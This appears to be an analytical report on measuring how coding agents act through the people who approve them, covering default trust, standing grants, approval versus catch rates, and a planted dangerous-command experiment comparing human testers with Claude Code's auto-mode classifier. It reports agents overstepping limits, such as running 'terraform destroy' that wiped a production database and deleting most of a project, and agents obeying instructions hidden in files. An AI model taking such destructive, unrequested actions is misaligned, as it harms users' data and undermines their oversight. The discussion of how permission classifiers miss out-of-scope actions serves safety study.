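# Measuring what AI models can do through people who trust them by default

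## How an AI model acts through people, and what can be measured

An AI model such as Claude or GPT produces text, which has no effect until something acts on it. Sometimes a program does this alone, but often a person carries out the text or allows a program to do so. For example, a coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it edit files and run commands on a computer. When the agent writes a command that deletes files, its software can show the command to the developer and ask whether to run it. The command then deletes the files only if the developer presses "yes".

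The detail a developer has to notice in that moment can be very small. The programmer Willison (2025) published a command that wiped most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are ordinary project folders, but the last two characters, `~/`, refer to the user's entire home directory.

A person can also approve an agent's action simply by not stopping it. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter alexeyondata, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes moving a website to Amazon's cloud in February 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud systems and keeps a file recording which ones exist. That file was still on his old laptop, so Terraform began building everything again, and he asked the agent to remove the duplicates. The agent later wrote that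 it would run `terraform destroy` because that would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this looked logical and did not stop it. He had not noticed that the agent had meanwhile loaded the old file, which listed the live systems of his online course platform. The command deleted those systems, along with a database holding two and a half years of student work and its automatic backups. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reported Grigorev's own conclusion that he had over-relied on the agent and so removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

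### Affordances, default trust and standing grants

An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to an AI system in its setting. This sense of the term comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2023 paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. Their stock example is internet access, which lets a model do more without making it any cleverer. They also count what a system could do with affordances it has yet to obtain. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but with a web browser it can find a calculator and use that.

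Sharkey and colleagues list monitors "and the people looking at them" among a system's interfaces, alongside robotic actuators, and they treat the number of people a system interacts with as one determinant of its affordances. A human channel is a route by which a model's output affects the world because a person acts on it or lets it take effect. Examples include approving a command, following a chatbot's advice, and handing over a password, which opens further channels.

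Default trust covers what people accept from a model out of habit, without checking the item and without any special effort to persuade them. Much of the worry about AI and people concerns persuasion, which changes a person's mind. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal used by researchers, and which manipulates them into giving it internet access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) want policymakers to prepare for advanced systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting the systems more affordances and more permission to use them. A rough test for default trust is to imagine a model's request without the argument for it. If the developer would have approved it anyway, the approval came from default trust.

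Grigorev's account contains both. Earlier in the job, the agent had advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. The advice turned out to be correct, but Grigorev had his own view and overruled the agent to save five or ten dollars a month. The agent later proposed a far more dangerous step, `terraform destroy`, on which he had no particular view, and he let it run. This is one anecdote, and the agent's one-line reason for that step may have helped persuade him a little. Still, a measurement of how well models win arguments would have been a poor predictor of what this user allowed.

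Many actions are never approved individually because they fall under a standing grant, a permission that someone gives once and that covers later actions. Claude Code offers standing grants that vary in scope. When the agent wants to fetch something from the web, the user can approve that one command or add a rule that allows such commands from then on. In Accept Edits mode, according to Anthropic, the software automatically approves file edits and a fixed list of commands inside the working folder, including `rm`, the delete command. Another option allows an action for the rest of the session. Anthropic says that pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a request used to select that option and discard the comment, so a user could give a standing grant by accident.

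Users may also misjudge how much permission they have given. When started in a new folder, Claude Code used to display a warning asking whether the user trusted the files there. GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025) reports that the warning did not make clear that answering yes also allowed Claude Code to execute those files without further confirmation. Anthropic has since reworded the warning.

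Permission granted for one task can also remain in place after the task is done. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the reports, and prompts that gave users too little information to judge were a factor in 31. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI found a similar pattern in a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, he said this happened most often when users had given the company's Codex agent full access without a sandbox (a barrier around the files a program can touch) or automatic review.

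Under a standing grant, one approval may cover several hundred later commands, so measuring a channel by counting clicks can miss most of what people allow.

### What earlier research on automation found

Psychologists and engineers had studied this kind of reliance for decades before language models existed. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field much of its vocabulary. They called overreliance on automation "misuse" and found that it leads people to monitor the machine badly or make biased decisions. They called neglect of automation "disuse". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

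The two kinds of misuse that matter most here are automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and complacency, the poor monitoring of a machine that seems to be working well. Researchers had usually treated them as separate problems, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, proposed a single model of both based on attention. They found that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A developer who starts an agent and turns to something else while it works is in a similar situation.

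Parasuraman and Riley's explanation of disuse, the neglect of automation, also applies to approval prompts. People commonly come to ignore alarms that go off falsely, and designers cause this when they set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the software requires approval for every command, 999 of the 1,000 prompts are false alarms. A developer who stops reading them is both neglecting the alarm and over-relying on the agent.

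*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the older findings to AI agents. It cites the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators' skill and awareness decay more as a system can do more, leaving them least prepared when their help is most needed. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which users who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a position paper, and it makes a good case that the old mechanisms also operate with agents. The size of the effect for a given tool and group of users is a separate question that cannot be answered from the studies of ships and paper mills.

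### Counting effects through a channel

A simple product puts the pieces in order:

**expected effects through a channel = requests per period × share that are unwanted × pass-through rate × share not undone or caught later**

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents make 100,000 requests a month and 100 of them (one in 1,000) are unwanted. If reviewers let 40% of the unwanted requests through, 40 take effect. If people later catch or undo half of those, 20 have lasting effects.

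*Requests per period* has to include actions that run under standing grants, for the reason above. A request can also be advice or a proposed code change, depending on the channel.

*The share that are unwanted* covers harmful actions and actions nobody asked for. It reflects the model's propensity, or how often it attempts such actions, but does not imply malice. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model's most common failure was taking an action that did not match what the user wanted (130 of 290). In 21 reports, the model followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file or web page. This factor is hard to measure. One demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, but evaluators need a representative sample of all the settings in which people use the model to show how inclined it is to do so.

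*The pass-through rate* is the share of unwanted actions that get past the reviewer. It equals one minus the catch rate, the share that the reviewer stops. The pass-through rate is 100% where a standing grant applies and nothing else blocks the actions.

*The share not undone or caught later* depends on backups, luck and the type of harm. Grigorev got his database back after 24 hours because Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his account. His case strictly counts as undone, though he had a day of downtime and took on a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how well users recovered, 31% recovered easily, 29% recovered with substantial effort, and 40% permanently lost some or all of what was damaged. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports where that was known. These percentages come from events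 that somebody thought worth publishing. A developer who restores a file in ten seconds rarely writes about it, so 40% is probably too high for accidents in general. The 83% figure also looks too high, because harm that nobody noticed goes unreported.

Multiplying all four factors gives the risk, which is the number of lasting unwanted effects to expect from this model with these users. Leaving out the second factor gives the affordance, which is the number of unwanted actions that would get through and last if every request were unwanted. In the invented company, that is 100,000 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 20,000 a month. This monthly total is unrealistic, because developers who lost files would start reading the prompts and the pass-through rate would fall. The affordance is therefore more reliable as a figure per request, here 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or a one-in-five chance that the next unwanted request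 does lasting damage.

The risk and the affordance can change independently. If the developer halves the model's rate of unwanted requests, the risk halves but the affordance stays the same. The next model can still use it, and so can an attacker who gets instructions into the current one. The formula also gives every effect equal weight, so losing a test folder counts as much as losing a database.

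### Why a high approval rate says little

The approval rate is the share of all requests, harmless or harmful, that people accept. It is easy to record, but it is a poor measure of how careful people are when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves the other 999, for an approval rate of 99.9%. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a rate of 100%, only 0.1 percentage points higher.

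It gets worse once reviewers turn down harmless requests, as they do when they change their minds or want the job done another way. Take someone who refuses one request in fifty at random:

| Reviewer | Harmless requests approved (of 999) | Dangerous requests approved (of 1) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 999 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 999 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
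| Refuses one in fifty at random | 979 | 0.98 on average | 98% | 2% |

By approval rate the random refuser looks the strictest of the three, yet catches almost nothing.

The algebra shows that more data would not help. Write *u* for the share of requests that are dangerous, *h* for the share of harmless requests that people approve, and *p* for the pass-through rate. Then

approval rate = (1 − *u*) × *h* + *u* × *p*

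To recover *p* from a known approval rate, one subtracts the harmless part, *h*, and divides by *u*. When *u* is 0.001, this multiplies any error by 1,000, so a mistake of a tenth of a percentage point in *h* moves the estimate of *p* by about 100 points, its full range. An approval rate of 99% therefore doesn't show that people are careless, since nearly all the requests may have deserved approval, and a rate of 90% doesn't show that they are vigilant. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which requests were bad.

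### Where the evidence comes from

A planted-request experiment directly measures how often people let bad requests through. Researchers slip harmful or unrequested actions into a session and watch whether participants stop them. If 100 people each meet one planted request and 60 approve it, the pass-through rate is 60%, give or take about ten points. No other method isolates the pass-through rate so cleanly, but the result depends heavily on how conspicuous the researchers make the planted request. Participants may be more alert than usual because they know someone is studying them, or less careful because the files are not their own. Planted requests also tend to be far more frequent than real bad requests, since few people would sit through 1,000 prompts to meet a single bad one, and a person who has just seen one bad request reads the next prompt differently. Because the researchers set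 the share of unwanted requests, the experiment can't measure how often a model would make them.

Telemetry, the records of use that a product collects automatically, has the opposite strengths. It covers far more people than a laboratory could, doing their own work over months, and it is the natural source for how many requests agents make and how many users rely on standing grants. But it usually lacks labels for which requests were harmful. It also doesn't show how much attention people paid to what they approved. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether", and approvals from such a team would look much like a careful team's in a log. When a user interrupts an agent, the log records the interruption but not whether the user had caught a mistake or just thought of something better. The company that owns the product also decides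 which figures to publish.

In a natural experiment, people encounter a model's unwanted output in ordinary life and leave a trace that someone can count. For example, a model may recommend a software package that does not exist. If someone then registers a harmless package under that name, the downloads indicate that people followed the recommendation. This avoids the main objection to laboratory studies, because people are using their own machines and do not know that anyone is counting. The usual problem is that nobody knows how many people saw the recommendation, since a download counter does not record those who ignored it. The counter may also include downloads by automated programs.

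Each source thus supplies some of the four factors, and an estimate for a whole channel usually has to take the rest from other sources. The product is exact only if every factor describes the same requests, and factors from different sources seldom do. For example, in a company of ten developers, nine might review their agent's commands, 100 a day each, and let through 30% of the unwanted ones, while the tenth has turned approval off and runs 1,100 commands a day. The pass-through rate is 37% when averaged across developers but 68.5% when averaged across commands, because the tenth developer runs more than half of all commands and checks none of them. An estimate that applied the 37% rate to all of the company's commands would miss nearly half of the unwanted actions that get through.

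## The Claude Code approval experiment

Command approval suits a planted-request experiment well because the reviewer only answers yes or no. Anthropic published such an experiment on Claude Code in August 2026. Each of 1,053 testers encountered one clearly dangerous command, and 910 approved it.

### How a permission prompt works

To run a command, the model behind a coding agent writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and what to do with it. A typical request names the shell (the program that runs typed commands) and the command `npm test`. Before acting on the request, Claude Code's software checks whether anyone has to approve it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software applies the user's rules first, and actions that only read files in the project folder run without approval. In Manual mode, the software asks the user to approve most other actions,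 including file edits, shell commands and anything that reaches the network. After an approved command runs, the software returns the output to the model. If the user refuses, the software reports the refusal to the model, which can try another way.

The prompt shows the command, which may reveal little about its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. To judge that request properly, the user would have to read the script. Doing this for every prompt would take up much of the time the agent is supposed to save. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

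Auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026, gives the decision to a second AI model, called the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own commentary so the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, since an attacker may have hidden instructions there.

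The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. It reasons through the case and makes a final decision only if that check flags the action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. After a block, the agent gets the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

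### What the testers did

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so the code and files were not their own. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of a single permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would block the same commands.

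The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

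The testers' pass-through rate was therefore 86.4%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, and auto mode's was 11.0%. A dangerous command was nearly eight times as likely to get past a tester as past auto mode's classifier.

Adding a tester behind auto mode as a second check would have stopped only 6 more commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two reviewers' mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Presumably some commands were harder for both to recognise. Multiplying the two reviewers' pass-through rates therefore underestimates the share of commands that get past both, giving 9.5% instead of the actual 10.4%. The error is small in this case because the testers stopped so few commands.

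### Session length and habituation

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring, is the obvious explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, but some of the fall could come from differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

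Earlier research makes it likely that habituation played a part. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, tracked how well users heeded permission warnings over three weeks. Adherence fell substantially, but much more slowly among users whose warnings kept changing in appearance. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites a study in which attention to a repeated message dropped from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

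The three experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* come closest to the situation of someone using a coding agent. They found that people who get used to ordinary notifications can also respond less to security warnings, and that this may happen even when they can consciously tell the two apart. The effect is smaller when warnings look different or require a different response. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous prompt differed from the harmless ones only in its text. To make such prompts stand out, the software would have to know which commands are dangerous, and then it could just block them.

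Fatigue within a session cannot be the whole explanation, because testers let through about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Phone users were similarly inattentive to the list of permissions that Android used to show only when they installed an app. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, examined whether users read this list. In the laboratory, 17% of participants looked at the permissions during installation and 42% did not know they existed, according to slides by co-author Egelman (2012). These participants had presumably installed apps before, and some of Anthropic's testers may have used coding agents before, so both groups could already have had a habit of paying little attention.

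### What users approve in ordinary use

Anthropic's usage records cover people doing their own work, who approved 93% of permission prompts according to the company's March 2026 post and 97% according to its August post. Most of these prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so neither figure measures how often users catch harmful requests. The increase does not show that users grew careless, because the agent may have made better requests or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

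In plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes a plan before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, since a plan describes a whole piece of work and arrives before any of it has happened. But rejecting a plan also serves a different purpose from refusing a permission request. The option for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell the agent what to change, so someone who likes most of a plan but wants a different database would choose it. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would stop.

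Developers' accounts suggest they are more careful than the experiment found. In a survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most respondents (76.6%) said they check more closely when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and these requests include many of the commands that people would call clearly dangerous. The gap between these answers and the 13.6% catch rate may come partly from people overrating their own diligence and partly from people reading commands without understanding them.

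Developers who review code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about approving their agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approve at least one type without close review. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% do. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approve at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not aware of any. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more.

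### Standing grants in Claude Code

Approval rates leave out requests that never produce a prompt. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are broader than they look. For example, `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that starts Python, and a Python program can do almost anything, including deleting files or sending them to a stranger. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% have a rule for Python or a similar interpreter, which it considers essentially the same as allowing every command. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who has written a shell rule has in effect allowed the agent to run any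 shell command.

Bypass mode goes further and turns off almost all prompts and safety checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in it. About 62% of users have used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than new ones.

If dangerous requests are spread evenly over sessions, and people catch 13.6% of them in ordinary sessions and none in bypass sessions, a rough estimate of the overall human catch rate is 0.75 × 13.6%, or about 10%. Allow-rules would lower it further, as would longer bypass sessions, which seem likely when nobody has to click to approve requests. However, some people run bypass mode only in an isolated environment, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends, and a bad command can do much less damage there.

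### How far the result carries

The testers had little to lose, because a command that wiped the disk would have wiped only a study environment. A tester who realized this might reasonably have let it run. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Developers working on their own production systems therefore probably catch more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, but they would have to catch nearly four times that share to stop half.

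But the danger was also unusually plain. Anthropic's engineers write that when an overeager agent goes too far in real work, the action looks like reasonable problem-solving. `terraform destroy` looked logical to Grigorev for the same reason. People might catch fewer than 13.6% of actions like that, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two biases is larger. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan that gives some support for the general pattern. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated agent, and a human explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

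A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts. If they refused 3%, as users generally do, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. That would mean they were reading some of the prompts, but not many.

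Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because a low human catch rate supports its decision to make auto mode the default, which it announced in the same post. It describes the planted commands only as "clearly dangerous". If they came from the categories that the classifier has instructions to block, such as mass deletion, auto mode's 89% catch rate partly reflects that choice. Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode beats constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that use hidden instructions.

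In March, Anthropic had been more cautious about auto mode, writing that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The August experiment does not contradict this, because it measured typical reviewers and had no group told to be careful.

The experiment's largest gap is that it planted only one kind of danger, which can matter a lot. When auto mode was tested on other kinds of action in March, its classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

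Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this weakness independently. They gave agents 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files, in which the request often left part of the permitted scope unstated. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete stale files for certain tickets without saying to delete only the user's own. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the intended scope and blocked 19 of the 52 that the user would have wanted. When the researchers added a sentence stating the scope and resubmitted the same actions, the checker approved only 8% of the out-of-scope ones. With the original requests, the checkers in two rival agents, Codex and Qwen Code, approved 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions. The tasks came from an earlier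 test of auto mode by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*. According to Yang and colleagues, auto mode approved most out-of-scope actions in that test too.

| Actions put to auto mode | Number | Share let through | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic |
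| Real actions by overeager agents | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Actions outside an unstated scope | 24 | 54% | Yang and colleagues |
| The same 24 actions, with the scope stated | 24 | 8% | Yang and colleagues |

Some of these figures are imprecise because the samples are small. With 52 actions, a measured miss rate of 17% is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's checker three times on the same 24 actions and the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the actions. The classifier also ran on different models in different tests.

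Still, the 54% points to one of a human reviewer's main advantages, which the tester experiment could not measure. A developer who asks an agent to delete old files usually knows which ones belong to colleagues, while the classifier has this information only if someone writes it down. Anthropic's testers lacked such knowledge too, because they were working on unfamiliar code. Developers might do better than auto mode on actions of this kind if they read the prompt.

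### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

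This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random. Auto mode was still optional, and the people who chose it may have worked on different projects or written clearer instructions. Someone about to change a production database might well have stayed in manual mode because the work was risky. Choices like that alone would produce more serious harm in manual sessions, whichever reviewer was better.

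Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer when both are equally safe. Suppose that each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful. A valid comparison would need the number of harmful sessions among all sessions in each mode, which Anthropic did not give.

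Even taken at face value, the real sessions show a smaller advantage for auto mode than the experiment does. Serious harm in those sessions was 2.6 times as common with manual approval as with auto mode, while in the experiment dangerous commands were nearly eight times as likely to get past the testers as past auto mode. The experiment's ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much harm switching to auto mode prevents.

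### The change of default

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, although some were asked whether they wanted to switch. Version 2.1.283 extended the default to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) had described this change by September 28. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

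For these users, the classifier's pass-through rate now matters more than the human one. Humans let through 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands and the classifier lets through 11.0%, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for the same number to get through. Auto mode lets agents work longer without stopping, and Anthropic says its business customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests. That increase is far too small to offset the lower pass-through rate. The calculation does not cover actions outside an unstated scope, because no human catch rate is available for them.

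People can still approve an action that the classifier has blocked, and they answer prompts again after repeated blocks. Dangerous actions should be much more common among these cases than among Manual mode prompts. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89% of dangerous requests and 0.4% of harmless ones, then nearly one blocked action in five is dangerous, compared with about one prompt in 1,000 in Manual mode. Users may read the rare prompts that follow blocks more carefully, or they may approve them to get a stalled agent moving again. Anthropic planted its experiment's commands among routine prompts, so the 13.6% catch rate may not apply here.

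## How much autonomy users grant coding agents over time

Anthropic's approval experiment observed each tester in a single session, but developers use coding agents for months and can change how closely they supervise them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) compared new and experienced users across millions of interactions. Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more.

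### What Anthropic recorded

Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company can follow a session from start to finish. It divided sessions into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. Anthropic also studied its public API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software. It could not reliably link API requests into sessions, so it analysed individual tool calls with the surrounding instructions and conversation.

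Anthropic could read how long a turn lasted directly from logs. It had Claude judge how complex a task was or whether a human was involved by reading each item in context and choosing a category, including options such as "not inferable" for unclear cases. Claude also grouped similar items into clusters, and the system dropped any cluster that came from too few customers. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying transcripts, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

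This protects users, but it makes consistent mistakes by the classifying model hard to spot. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, compared some of the model's labels with telemetry. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. Telemetry can't be used to check labels for things the software doesn't record, such as whether a user understood a command.

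### Auto-approval and interruptions

Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without any manual approval, in about 20% of their sessions. Users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

These curves may exaggerate how much individuals change. They cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, five months before the study appeared, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, so the average can rise as lighter users drop out of the comparison, even if nobody changes a setting. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from people switching to a setting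 they already wanted.

Anthropic explains the rise in interruptions partly by the rise in auto-approval. Someone who approves each action can refuse at the prompt, while someone on auto-approval has to interrupt. Suppose this were the whole explanation, so that experience changed only how often people use auto-approval, and suppose sessions of both kinds had equally many turns. Users would then have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others:

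- New users: 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%
- Experienced users: 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

A gap that large seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more for other reasons. Anthropic suggests that they attempt harder tasks and are better at recognizing when the agent needs help.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their work with coding agents. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The rate stayed stable over time, although the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. The stable rate is compatible with Anthropic's curve, which tracks experience instead of calendar time, and it shows that people can delegate much more without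 interrupting more.

### Why turns stop

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). None of these common reasons is specifically about preventing harm, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. If the 32% figure also applies to experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

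Claude also classified why the agent itself stopped, using 500,000 completed turns. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to request missing credentials, tokens or access (12%) and to get approval or confirmation (11%).

In those stops, the agent is asking for access it doesn't already have. A user who pastes in a password may be giving the agent lasting access, since the password usually still works after the task is done. Anthropic did not report how often users agreed or how much access they gave.

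By a rough estimate, Claude Code asks a user for credentials or access about once every 70 sessions, or once every two weeks for someone who starts five sessions a day. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues studied, it stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. If 12% of those stops were for credentials or access, about one turn in 280 would contain such a request, and Anthropic puts a typical session at about four turns. Requests could be more frequent, because Anthropic found that the agent stops to ask at a higher rate than Baumann and colleagues reported.

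### The longest turns

The median turn in Anthropic's data lasts about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. At four turns a session, roughly one session in 250 includes a turn above that length.

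The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models cannot be the only cause, and that users were also gaining trust and setting more ambitious tasks.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on Claude Code telemetry that an analytics vendor gathered from other companies, reports even longer turns:

| Source | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
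|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 45 seconds | over 45 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | about 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

Jellyfish Research defines a turn differently, as the time between one human input and the next. It also adds a minute to every turn, so its median cannot be below one minute. Its longest turns include a lot of waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process.

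Jellyfish Research also reports that 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, meaning a person was active at most 30% of the time. But the telemetry records only interaction, so a developer who is reading the agent's output counts as absent. A long stretch between inputs will also show little human activity almost by definition. The 83% figure therefore does not measure how many of these agents ran unwatched.

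The number of actions per prompt is a better guide than minutes to how much a user lets through at once. According to Anthropic, each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. Users the model rated as novices at their task set off about five actions per prompt, and those it rated as experts about twelve. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Permission prompts therefore concern decisions that users mostly leave to the agent.

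### Human involvement and human checking

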